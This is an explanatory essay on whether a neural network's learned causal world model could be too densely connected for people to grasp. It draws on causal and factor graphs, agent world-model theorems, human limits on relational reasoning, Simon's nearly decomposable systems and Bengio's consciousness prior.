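# Can a learned world model be too densely connected for humans to comprehend, even in principle?

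## What it means for a model to be dense and for a person to comprehend it

A world model is the part of a system that represents how its environment works, which the system uses to predict what will happen. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out several actions before it commits to one. Today researchers mostly study world models in neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's predictions more accurate. Nobody writes the world model by hand, so if the network has one, researchers have to find it after training.

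People tend to explain events by linking a few things at a time, as in "the lawn is wet because the sprinkler ran". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio turned this habit into a machine learning assumption, the "consciousness prior", that each piece of high-level knowledge involves only a few variables. A network without that assumption might predict well using a model in which nearly every variable is directly related to nearly every other. Whether a person could understand such a model, even in principle, depends heavily on what "dense", "comprehend" and "in principle" mean.

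"World model" is a loose term too. The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses that a world model needs to capture only the aspects of the world that matter for useful prediction and control. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that the label conflates a predictor, which estimates what is likely to happen next, a representation, which reduces raw observations to usable variables, and a causal model, which describes the mechanisms and so the effects of interfering with them. The worry about density concerns the causal model.

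### A sprinkler, rain and a wet lawn

A causal graph is a diagram with variables as nodes and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The standard teaching example is a garden. The version in *Causal reasoning in the sprinkler network*, a classroom exercise, has four yes/no variables: whether the sky is cloudy, whether the sprinkler is on, whether it rains and whether the grass is wet. Arrows run from cloud to both sprinkler and rain, and from each of those to wet grass. Half of all days are cloudy. The sprinkler runs on 50% of clear days and 10% of cloudy ones, and rain falls on 20% of clear days and 80% of cloudy ones. The grass stays dry if there is neither sprinkler nor rain, is wet with probability 0.9 if there is just one, and is wet with probability 0.99 if there are both.

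These numbers fix the probability of every combination of the four variables, through a product:

P(cloud, sprinkler, rain, wet) = P(cloud) × P(sprinkler | cloud) × P(rain | cloud) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain)

A factor graph represents a joint probability distribution as such a product of factors, each depending on a subset of the variables. When drawn, it has a circle for each variable, a square for each factor, and lines from each square to the variables in that factor. A factor's order is the number of variables it joins, which must be considered together. The largest order here is 3, for the factor that joins grass, sprinkler and rain. In general, a variable with k direct causes needs a factor of order k + 1.

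The graph is a causal model, which Poole and Mackworth (2023), in lecture slides for their textbook on artificial intelligence, define as one that predicts the effects of interventions. They define an intervention as a change to a variable by some mechanism outside the model. Suppose someone looks out and sees the sprinkler running. It runs on 30% of days, and five sixths of those are clear, so the chance of rain is 5/6 × 20% + 1/6 × 80%, or 30%. Now suppose instead that someone switches the sprinkler on, whatever the weather. To calculate the chance of rain, we delete the factor P(sprinkler | cloud), which erases the arrow into the sprinkler, set the sprinkler to "on" and leave all the other factors alone. Switching the sprinkler on gives no evidence about the clouds, so the chance of rain stays at 50%. A complete record of which things occur together is enough to calculate the 30%, but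 we need the arrows to work out that the answer is 50% when someone switches the sprinkler on.

### Dense weights, dense features, dense causal links

A causal model is sparse if each variable depends directly on few others, and dense if it depends on many. A dense model can take far more numbers to describe. Suppose a model has 20 yes/no variables with at most 2 direct causes each. Two yes/no causes can combine in 4 ways, and each combination needs one probability, so at most 20 × 4 = 80 probabilities describe the whole model. If each variable instead depends on all the earlier ones, the first needs 1 probability, the second 2, the third 4, and the twentieth 524,288, for a total of 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575. At one number per second, a person could read the sparse model in 80 seconds, but the dense one would take about twelve days without sleep.

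The drawing gives little warning of this. The sparse graph has at most 37 arrows and the dense one 190, about five times as many, while the count of probabilities rises about 13,000-fold. Ten more variables would add at most 40 probabilities to the sparse model and take the dense one past a billion. (All this assumes that the factors are arbitrary tables. "The lawn is wet if any of these twenty sprinklers is on" ties 21 variables together and fits in one line. A dense model may therefore be compressible, that is, describable in far fewer symbols than a full listing would need.)

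Researchers also describe a network's weights or features as dense. The weights are dense if most units connect to most units in the neighbouring layers. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activations that stands for one property of the input or of the world, and features are dense if many of them are active at once. Neither kind of density determines whether the causal links are dense.

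A network can have dense weights even when each output depends on only one input. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x and y. Its first layer computes their sum and difference, and its second layer computes half the sum and half the difference of those two results. All eight weights are non-zero, but the outputs are simply x and y again. A network can also have sparse weights when its output depends on every input. For example, a network can check whether an odd number of twenty switches are on by using a tree of small units that each read two values. Its weights are very sparse, but flipping any one switch reverses the answer, whatever the state of the other nineteen. If a lamp in the world obeyed that rule, the factor for the lamp would have order 21. The lamp's graph could be redrawn sparsely by counting the tree's intermediate results as variables, so the density of a causal graph depends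 on the choice of variables.

The number of features active at once also doesn't determine how many causal links each feature has. A language model might activate only a few dozen features on any one sentence, while each feature, over all sentences, depends directly on hundreds of others. In a weather simulation, every cell of the grid is active at every moment because it always has a temperature, but over a short time step each cell depends directly only on its neighbours. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, makes causal links even harder to infer from the weights, so densely connected weights are poor evidence that the model they encode is densely connected.

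### Senses of "comprehend" and of "in principle"

In the weakest sense, comprehending a model means following one step, such as that the grass is wet with probability 0.99 given that the sprinkler ran and rain fell. It is harder to calculate by hand what the model would predict from some facts about the day. The most demanding sense is grasping the whole model well enough to answer what-if questions, including ones nobody has prepared for. Asked what would happen if the neighbours put a tent over the lawn, someone who grasps the garden model sees at once that the tent removes the arrow from rain to grass and changes nothing else.

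Density makes some kinds of comprehension harder than others. In the dense model with 20 variables, a single step is still easy to follow, because the person only has to find the row with the right nineteen values and read off one probability. If all nineteen values are known, that lookup is also the whole prediction. If only one is known, predicting the twentieth variable means summing over the 2^18 = 262,144 possible settings of the other eighteen. Answering a what-if question takes another sum of that kind, and the person still doesn't know why the answer is what it is. Each step in a sparse model is short, but when the links form many interlocking loops, exact predictions can still take a number of operations that grows exponentially.

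"In principle" can refer to what a person can hold in mind at once without notes, what people can work out with paper, software and unlimited time, or what any finite explanation could convey, however long it is and whatever concepts it uses. The dense 20-variable model is too much for an unaided mind, at least if its tables follow no simple rule. People with software can easily store and run it, since a million probabilities take up about 8 megabytes and a laptop adds up 262,144 terms in well under a second. It is still debatable whether a person who reads the answers off a screen has comprehended anything.

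A trained network is a finite list of numbers plus a finite recipe for using them, so all of its predictions follow from some finite text. The claim that no finite explanation could make a network comprehensible must therefore be about grasp rather than prediction. That claim is also far stronger than the claim that nobody could hold the model in their head, and evidence about human memory does not support it.

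### Why a network might hold a causal model at all

This matters only if networks learn more than surface patterns. The main formal reason to expect that they do is a pair of results from Google DeepMind. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision and receives a score that depends on that decision and on the environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best achievable. The agent must keep its regret low, without retraining, after every intervention on the environment, such as fixing a variable or shifting its value.

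Suppose a program in the garden opens a greenhouse roof when the chance of rain is below 40%. If it detects that the sprinkler is on, the chance of rain is 30%, so it should open the roof. If it then receives a report that someone jammed the sprinkler on, the chance is 50%, so it should keep the roof shut. A program that gets both cases right represents, in some form, the fact that the sprinkler does not cause the weather.

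The proof generalises this by mixing two interventions that call for different decisions, applying one with probability q and the other the rest of the time. As q rises, the agent changes its decision at a value that depends on the probabilities in the environment, so each switching point gives an equation for those probabilities. Solving enough of these equations, one step upstream at a time, recovers the complete causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the score. The recovery is exact for an optimal agent and approximate for one with a little regret, since the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret and some weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

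The theorem applies only if the agent can cope with interventions on all the environment's variables and its best decision depends on what the environment is like. Even then, it does not cover a negligible set of finely tuned environments. The 2024 proof also requires that the decision not affect the parts of the environment that determine the score. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction.

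*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. It defines a world model as an approximation of the transition function, which gives the probability P of each next state for a given state and action. The agent fully observes an environment with fixed rules and finitely many states, all reachable from one another. If the agent can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then its choices alone determine every P to within √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 50 and 0.03 for n = 500. A second theorem proves that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from agents that care only about the immediate next outcome.

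*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the 2025 conditions to require only low average regret and to allow agents that choose partly at random. It also proves related results for agents that see only part of their environment. However, transition probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, so competence at many goals implies less causal knowledge than competence under many interventions.

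According to the blog post *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, the theorems reveal less about the inside of a network than their titles suggest, because they concern behaviour. An outsider who questions the agent in the right way can reconstruct a causal graph over variables the outsider has chosen, but it does not follow that the agent consults any such graph or divides the world into the same variables. That objection seems right, and Richens and colleagues themselves say their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it.

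Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, instead examine a network's activations. By their criteria, the network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, turns those activations into a simplified image of the world. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could get that image from the raw input. For messy real-world cases, they suggest admitting only images that a person can reasonably describe. This is practical for experiments, but it would exclude any world model that no person could describe, which is the kind in question here.

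Actual networks may also fail to meet the theorems' conditions. Quanta's article reports the view that the language models of its time had learned "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb. It cites a model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. This is consistent with the theorems, because a model that fails when a few streets are closed is not robust in the required sense. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models? (2025)* describes the overall evidence as mixed.

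Neither theorem limits how many direct causes a variable may have. Richens and Everitt hope that one can extract an "interpretable" causal model of a system from any sufficiently capable and robust agent that controls it. But the procedure extracts the environment's own graph over the chosen variables, so the denser the environment's causal links, the harder the graph is to read. An imperfect agent, meaning one with some regret, need not learn every weak link. Richens and colleagues likewise note that agents with lower success rates or shorter horizons need only relatively sparse models of the more common transitions. So if the world contains many weak links, the causal model an agent must have would become denser as the agent improved.

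## How many interacting variables a person can handle, and how decomposition gets round the limit

The more direct causes a variable has, the larger its factor, and people working in their heads begin to struggle with quite small factors. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) tested 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with the kind of data in the test. Each problem had bar graphs of fictitious data on an everyday topic, such as people's taste in cakes, and an incomplete written description that participants had to complete to match the graphs.

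The graphs showed statistical interactions. Two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 6 out of 10 and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4. Freshness then adds 1 point for chocolate and 4 points for carrot, and this 3-point gap is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If the gap is 3 points for iced cakes but 1 point for plain ones, the interaction is three-way. If icing changes the gap for rich cakes but not for low-fat ones, the interaction is four-way. Each extra variable with two values doubles the number of bars in the graph, from 4 for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one.

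People usually handle a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones, which makes their capacity hard to measure. Interactions are hard to break up this way. For example, knowing the positions of nineteen of the odd-number lamp's twenty switches is not enough to work out whether it is lit. Halford's team also kept the amount of reading roughly constant by comparing each four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions, which has the same number of bars (16) and about as many words.

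The participants solved four-way problems significantly less accurately and more slowly than three-way ones, and on five-way problems they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell. After the harder problems, they said they "kept losing information" or "just lost track", according to a press summary, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005).

Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a version of the task to 86 university students who knew little about interactions beforehand. (The study was mainly about warm-up exercises, and the type of warm-up made no clear difference to accuracy.) After worked examples and practice, each student answered two problems of each kind by choosing from four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Pooling all the students gives these results:

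| Problem | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 158 of 172 (92%) | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 144 of 172 (84%) | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 144 of 172 (84%) | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 123 of 172 (72%) | 65 seconds |

Accuracy falls fairly gradually in Du and Sun's data, and near-beginners still got most of the four-way problems right. The study did not include five-way interactions, so it does not test the most striking result from 2005.

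A four-way interaction links four causes and a rating, so its factor has order 5. The theory behind the experiment comes from Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, who counted in the same way. They estimated that people can process about four dimensions at once, which would limit them to three-way interactions. The 2005 problems gave some help by describing a preference for fresh over frozen cakes as a single thing, which merges freshness with the rating and leaves four things to relate. So the limit is a factor order of about four, or five with that help. Halford and colleagues call it a soft limit, and people do differ. When 30 academics and graduate students were asked for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, ten answered two-way, fourteen three-way and six four-way.

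The experiment tested people on only one kind of problem, unaided and timed. Its descriptions also had to express differences between differences between differences, so some of the failure on five-way problems may be due to the wording rather than the number of variables. The data fall well short of supporting Halford's claim, in the University of Queensland press release *How much information is too much information?* (2005), that we would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world. Perhaps nobody can picture five dimensions, but students routinely calculate distances in them by adding two more squared terms under the square root in the three-dimensional formula.

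### Items, links and chunks

The number four also appears in research on working memory, the temporary store in which people hold information while they use it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven chunks. A chunk is several items that a person has learned to treat as one unit, as a reader treats the letters c, a and t as the word "cat". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, lowered the estimate to about four, and *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. The size of the chunks seems to matter little. In experiments described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who were prevented from silently rehearsing recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words.

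Cowan has argued that the limit on reasoning is just this limit on storage, because anyone who relates four things must keep four things in mind. Phillips and Niki (2002), in *Separating Relational from Item Load Effects in Paired Recognition*, disagree. They scanned people's brains while the people memorised lists of paired characters. The list AB, CD, EF has six different characters, but any one of them identifies its pair. The list AB, AD, CB has only four, but A and B each occur twice, so people must also remember which characters go together. Some regions towards the side and front of the brain were more active for lists of the second kind, but not for lists that merely had more characters. This suggests that remembering links adds a load beyond that of remembering the characters. However, the difference between the lists had little effect on errors or response times, so the study gives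 little evidence about where any limit lies.

Behavioural evidence supports this. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that as a list of words gets longer, people increasingly answer with the wrong word from the list, but very rarely with a word that was not on it. They remember the words but lose track of which belongs where. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that working memory and reasoning have related limits, measured in items for memory and in relationships between items for reasoning. A dense causal model would strain the limit on reasoning, because it has many links even when it has few variables.

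### Getting past four

Everyone reasons about more than four things. Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe two techniques that make this possible. The first is segmentation, which means doing a task in small steps, one after another. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but none of them is demanding. The psychologist John Sweller analysed a harder example: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? This is surprisingly frustrating to do in one's head. On paper, we can call today T, so the day before yesterday is T − 2 and five days after that is T + 3. If T + 3 is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Even the odd-number lamp becomes easy for someone who knows the rule, because they can go along the switches one at a time and remember only whether the count so far is odd or even.

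Another of Du and Sun's experiments shows how much it helps to proceed in steps. They asked 220 students to put letters in order, without notes, from clues such as B < G and G > K. The students scored 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. Adding the fourth letter barely lowered scores, probably because the students could place the letters one at a time, whereas adding a fourth variable to an interaction lowered scores by 12 percentage points.

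The other technique is chunking. Velocity is distance divided by time, which relates three quantities, but a driver reads it as one number off a dial. Acceleration then relates two velocities and a time, and force relates a mass and an acceleration. Halford and colleagues argue that people can build up to very advanced concepts this way without ever processing more than four dimensions at once. While people are using a chunk, however, they can't access the relations inside it. To work out how the speed would change if the same trip took twice as long, the driver has to unpack velocity into distance and time again. Chunking takes practice with items that reliably go together, which is why an expert can take in a situation that overwhelms a beginner.

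Segmenting and chunking can both fail. To divide a task into steps, a person needs a plan, which is hard to make without first understanding how the parts of the task relate. A teacher can supply the plan, as with long addition, but there may be no teacher for a new problem. So a network's world model might be easy to follow in steps that nobody has found yet. People who can neither segment nor chunk often fall back on a simpler picture of the problem. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment on three variables and then analysing them two at a time, which gets most of the conclusions right but misses the three-way interaction. This seems worse than getting stuck, because the person may not notice that anything is wrong.

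It is sometimes easy to check whether a relation can be split. Halford and colleagues suggest breaking it into smaller relations, then joining them to see whether the original comes back. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. We can record these facts in two lists, one of who played what (John tennis, John soccer, Mark soccer) and one of where each sport was played (tennis at the school, soccer at the park). Joining the lists on sport gives back exactly the three original facts, so this relation among person, sport and place can be split into two relations between pairs.

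Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. This adds "soccer at the school" to the second list, and joining the lists now implies that John played soccer at the school, which is false. A third list of who was at which place doesn't help, because John was at the school for tennis. All three lists are correct and complete, but a person still has to consider player, game and place together to avoid the false conclusion. In a factor graph, splitting a relation in this way replaces one large factor with several smaller ones. When the relation can't be split, the large factor has to stay.

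### Tests with machine learning models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people understand machine learning models of different sizes. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants saw models that predicted the prices of New York apartments from either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw how the model weighted its inputs, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, such as a badly wrong price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that information overload made these mistakes harder to notice.

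These models were linear, which means they multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. An extra bathroom adds the same amount to the price whatever the other seven inputs are. Because the inputs don't interact, a person can work out the prediction on paper, one input at a time. So the experiments show that a longer model is more work and more distracting, but they don't test whether people can grasp eight variables that must be considered jointly, which would be twice Halford's limit of four.

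Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested people on sets of if-then rules, which can contain interactions. Participants had to work out what the rules implied, check a suggested answer, or judge whether changing an input would change the answer. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same terms recurred. People took longer with more complex rules, and new concepts slowed them down more than repeated terms did. This doesn't show that chunking fails to save effort, because participants had only just met the concepts, and a definition that someone has to keep looking up is not yet a chunk.

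Neither study puts the limit at a particular number of variables. Participants could consult the model while they answered, and larger models mostly increased the time they took and the errors they made, as one would expect if people worked through the models in pieces.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Segmentation and chunking work only on systems that allow them. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, described such systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between groups. The groups may form larger groups in a hierarchy.

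Simon illustrates this with a building that has perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room will have almost the same temperature, but the rooms will still differ. After several days the temperature will be nearly uniform throughout the building. We can more or less ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes. Over the next few days the other rooms do matter, but we need only their average temperatures.

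In general, each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. A person can therefore study one room in detail, replace it with its average temperature, and then study how the rooms affect one another. The average is a chunk, and in this case it leaves out little that matters.

Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems to be common. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds the watch in a single go, and it falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. The other makes stable units of ten parts, then combines ten units into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the first watchmaker completes a watch in about one attempt out of 23,000 (0.99^1000), while the second completes about nine out of ten units (0.99^10).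 Simon thought that evolution, too, would produce complex systems far more quickly from stable intermediate forms.

### A thousand variables in groups of ten

The watch's groups of ten also show how much decomposition can reduce the work of understanding a system. A dense model with 1,000 variables has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, any of which could matter. Suppose instead that the system is nearly decomposable into ten blocks, each made of ten groups of ten variables. Each group and each block can then be summarized by one number, as a room can by its average temperature.

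| Level | Sets of ten | Pairs to study | Pairs of variables covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables in a group | 100 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Groups in a block | 10 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Blocks in the whole | 1 | 45 | 450,000 |
| Total | 111 | 4,995 | 499,500 |

Each set of ten has 45 pairs, so the 111 sets have 4,995, exactly one hundredth of the original number, and nobody has to consider more than ten items at once. At one minute per pair, going through them takes about two working weeks instead of four working years. The reduction is greater for interactions among more variables. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three variables out of 1,000, but the 111 sets contain only 13,320 groups of three in total.

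A group of ten exceeds the limit of four, but this hardly matters if the links are only pairwise, because a person can look at the pairs one by one. Sets of four would also work, and 1,024 variables would then need five levels, 341 sets and 2,046 pairs. But if all ten variables in a group interact jointly and follow no simple rule, the group alone needs a table with 2^10 = 1,024 rows, and no hierarchy above it makes that table easier to grasp.

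The scheme fails if there are strong links between variables in different groups. At the upper two levels, 495 pairs of summaries replace 495,000 pairs of variables, which works only if those variables affect each other through the summaries. If 1% of the 495,000 pairs are exceptions, in which one variable strongly affects the other directly, they add 4,950 pairs and nearly double the work. If 10% are exceptions, they add 49,500 pairs, about ten times as many as the whole original scheme had. The summaries also become unreliable, because two groups with the same average can now have different effects.

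Weak links can also cause problems if there are enough of them. Each variable has 9 neighbours in its own group and 990 variables outside it. Suppose a link inside the group has strength 1 and a link to the outside has strength 0.01. If the outside influences vary independently, they mostly cancel, and their typical combined effect is about 0.3 (0.01 × √990), compared with 3 (√9) from inside the group. But if they all act in the same direction, they add up to 9.9, more than the maximum of 9 from inside the group. A summary can capture this shared effect, as the average temperature of the other rooms does, but it can't capture a total that depends on exactly which of the 990 variables have which values.

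Simon wrote that if there are important complex systems without a hierarchy, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have. So we might understand the world because it is hierarchic, or it might seem hierarchic because we fail to notice the parts that are not. He did not try to settle which, although he thought his argument about evolution made the first explanation at least half the truth. There is no obvious reason why a network trained only to predict would miss the same parts. If regularities that don't fit into groups improve its predictions, it may learn them whether or not any person has noticed them.

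A model with a million variables can still be understandable piece by piece, even though an irregular interaction among only six may be more than anyone can hold in mind. The limit applies only to interactions that people can neither work through in small steps nor replace with chunks without losing something that matters to the prediction. Even then, the interaction may be compressible into a short rule, or people may learn new concepts that make it manageable.

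## Bengio's consciousness prior and its assumption of sparsity

In machine learning, a prior is an assumption that a learner makes before seeing any data. It leads the learner to favour some models over others that fit the data equally well. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed a prior for the top level of a neural network, where the network represents concepts of the kind people put into words. He assumed that each piece of knowledge at this level relates only a few concepts. If that were true of a network's world model, each piece might fit within Halford's limit of about four variables.

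Bengio uses "consciousness" to mean the part of thinking that people can report in language, and he sets aside subjective experience and the sense of self. He starts from global workspace theory, in which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that only a few pieces of information at a time enter working memory, and that the brain then broadcasts them to all its unconscious processes. Bengio argues that this bottleneck is useful to a learner because it suits the structure of high-level knowledge.

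### From a large unconscious state to a small conscious one

The 2019 revision of the paper describes the design in steps. At each moment t the network receives an observation x_t, such as a camera image. A part of the network called the encoder, F, combines the observation with the network's previous state to produce a new one:

h_t = F(x_t, h_(t−1))

Bengio calls h_t the unconscious state. It is very large because it contains everything the network could currently attend to. For a robot looking at blocks on a table, h_t might include the position, colour and material of every block, the hum of the fridge and the location of the door. The encoder should "disentangle" these, so that a simple operation on h_t can extract one without the others. Disentangled variables can still be statistically related. For example, forks and knives are separate concepts, but they tend to appear together.

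A second function, C, picks out a few elements of the unconscious state:

c_t = C(h_t, c_(t−1), m_(t−1), z_t)

The result, c_t, is the conscious state, which has only a handful of elements. C uses attention, which scores each element for its relevance to the context (the previous conscious state and the memory m_(t−1)) and passes on those with high scores. The last input, z_t, is random noise, which lets the same situation lead to different thoughts when the network explores plans or interpretations. M then updates the memory, m_t = M(m_(t−1), c_t), and may add the new thought to it. Each selected element has a name as well as a value, so "standing" and "fallen" can be recognised as two values of one variable, the state of the pile.

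The names matter for the verifier network, V(h_t, c_(t−k)). It takes the current unconscious state and a thought from k steps ago, and outputs a measure of how well they agree, such as the probability that the thought was true. If the robot predicted two seconds ago that a pile of blocks would fall, and there are now blocks all over the floor, the output should be high. This signal can be used to improve the encoder and the predictions. But it can't train the attention mechanism, because the easiest way to be right is to think only about trivial things, such as whether the table will still be there in a second. Bengio suggests rewarding variety and usefulness to the agent's goals, but leaves the right objective open.

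Bengio's first version, posted in 2017, already has the encoder, the attention step and the verifier. It has no memory term, makes no use of global workspace theory and, more importantly, has no factor graph. It requires only that the few attended elements combine into a statement that is true, highly probable or useful for decisions, which constrains only single thoughts. The 2019 revision makes a claim about the joint distribution of all the high-level variables, and so about how densely they can be connected.

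### A product of small, sharp factors

The revised paper writes the joint distribution as a factor graph:

P(S) = (∏_j f_j(S_j)) / Z

Here S is the set of all high-level variables, S_j is the subset that the factor f_j depends on, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the sprinkler network every factor was a conditional probability, so Z was 1. In general, a factor can assign any non-negative weight to each combination of its variables' values, with higher weights for values that fit together better.

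Every joint distribution can be written in this form, if necessary with a single factor that contains all the variables. Bengio therefore also assumes that each factor involves very few variables and that most factors make sharp predictions, meaning that some of a factor's variables are nearly certain given the others.

He suggests testing the idea on a problem such as predicting whether a pile of blocks will fall on or off a table. It is very hard to predict where each block will land, and harder still to predict the pixels of a future image, but a few high-level variables may be enough to predict the outcome. Suppose there are five yes/no variables: whether the pile leans, whether someone bumps the table, whether the pile falls, whether it stands near the edge, and whether a block lands on the floor. The first factor joins leaning, bumping and falling:

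| Pile leans | Table bumped | Weight if pile falls | Weight if pile stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 99 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 90 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 90 |
| Yes | Yes | 99 | 1 |

The second joins falling, the edge and the floor:

| Pile falls | Near the edge | Weight if a block lands on the floor | Weight if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 100 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 95 |
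| Yes | Yes | 95 | 5 |

If all five answers are yes, the product of the weights is 99 × 95 = 9,405. The products for all 32 combinations add up to Z = 80,000, so the probability that all five answers are yes is about 12%. Suppose we know that the pile leans, that it is near the edge and that someone has bumped the table. The combinations that match these facts have a total weight of 10,000, so the chance that a block lands on the floor is 9,405 / 10,000, or about 94%. If the pile were in the middle of the table instead, the chance would be 99 × 5 / 10,000, or about 5%.

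Each factor has order 3 and takes a sentence or two to describe. A leaning pile almost always falls if someone bumps the table, but a lean or a bump alone rarely brings it down. If a pile near the edge falls, a block usually lands on the floor. A person can combine these factors by segmentation, as in the letter-ordering puzzles, first working out whether the pile falls and then ignoring the lean and the bump, which no longer matter.

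The second assumption rules out weak factors. Suppose the colour of the top block changes the odds of falling from 50:50 to 51:50. Bengio thinks such a factor isn't worth including. That is reasonable for one factor, but the weights multiply, so 200 factors of this size that all favour falling raise the odds from 1:1 to about 52:1 (1.02^200). A learner that ignored all of them would miss a nearly certain prediction. Bengio seems to accept such losses, since he says we should think of the joint distribution as a "very rough approximation of the world" that helps an agent plan, reason and imagine.

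A variable can also depend directly on many others even when every factor is small. Bengio calls the factor graph sparse because its factors are small, but he notes that one variable can take part in many factors. For example, 1,000 variables could have a two-variable factor for every pair, or 499,500 factors in all, and every variable would then depend directly on every other. A person could state any one of these factors in a sentence and still have little idea what they imply together.

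### The evidence from language

Bengio bases the prior mainly on how people express knowledge. A sentence relates only a few concepts, and it is rarely worth saying unless it is likely to be true. The facts and rules of older AI systems have the same form, as do knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France".

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, give the example "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which involves very few variables but strongly predicts where the ball will end up. They argue that this should surprise us, because it is very hard to find a similar rule that predicts one pixel of an image from three others. Strong rules about few variables exist only if the variables are well chosen, and everyday words seem to be good choices.

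This is good evidence about the knowledge people put into words, but weaker evidence about the world. People with small working memories would speak in short sentences whatever the world was like. Goyal and Bengio suggest that evolution may have enforced sparse factor graphs by limiting working memory. Perhaps that limit persisted because the world really does have sparse high-level structure, or perhaps a larger memory had too many drawbacks and we make do with sparse models. Short sentences are consistent with both explanations.

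Bengio also means the prior to cover only part of what a mind knows. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, sequential and easy to put into words. A good Go player may know in less than a second that a move is strong but struggle to say why. Bengio assigns this knowledge to System 1, which the prior doesn't cover. He adds that even a conscious state is generally richer than the sentence that reports it, as with visual imagery or art.

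Goyal and Bengio write that much of what our brains know cannot easily be translated into language, and that words are mostly pointers to this intuitive knowledge. Their assumptions could not cover a whole world model, so they propose a separate subsystem for the knowledge they leave out. Knowledge that can be put into words can also become intuitive. Someone learning a language may begin by slowly applying rules of grammar, then become fluent and forget the rules. So a network built to their design would have some knowledge that people could read and probably a great deal that they could not.

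### Causes, words and local changes

Goyal and Bengio propose the sparse factor graph as one of several inductive biases, which are anything that makes a learning algorithm prefer some solutions to others. Another is that the high-level variables generally correspond to words or short phrases. To encourage this, they suggest training networks on language together with the things it refers to.

Goyal and Bengio also propose that these variables are often causes and effects, and they mark each variable in a causal factor as one or the other. The 2019 factor graph has no arrows, so it can record that altitude and temperature go together, but not which causes which. A model with the right causal direction predicts that moving up a mountain makes the air colder, and that cooling the air does not change the altitude.

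They prefer a factor graph to an ordinary causal graph partly because people often know several separate rules about the same effect. A pile of blocks may fall if someone bumps the table, a child pulls out the bottom block or the cat jumps on the pile. In a causal graph, these three causes and their effect form one factor of order 4. In a factor graph, each rule can have its own factor of order 2, provided the causes don't interact. A general rule such as "If a person is hungry, they look for food" also applies to billions of people, so a model with a huge number of factors may need only a few distinct rules. This partly answers the worry about 499,500 factors, since a person might need to learn only the rules that generate them.

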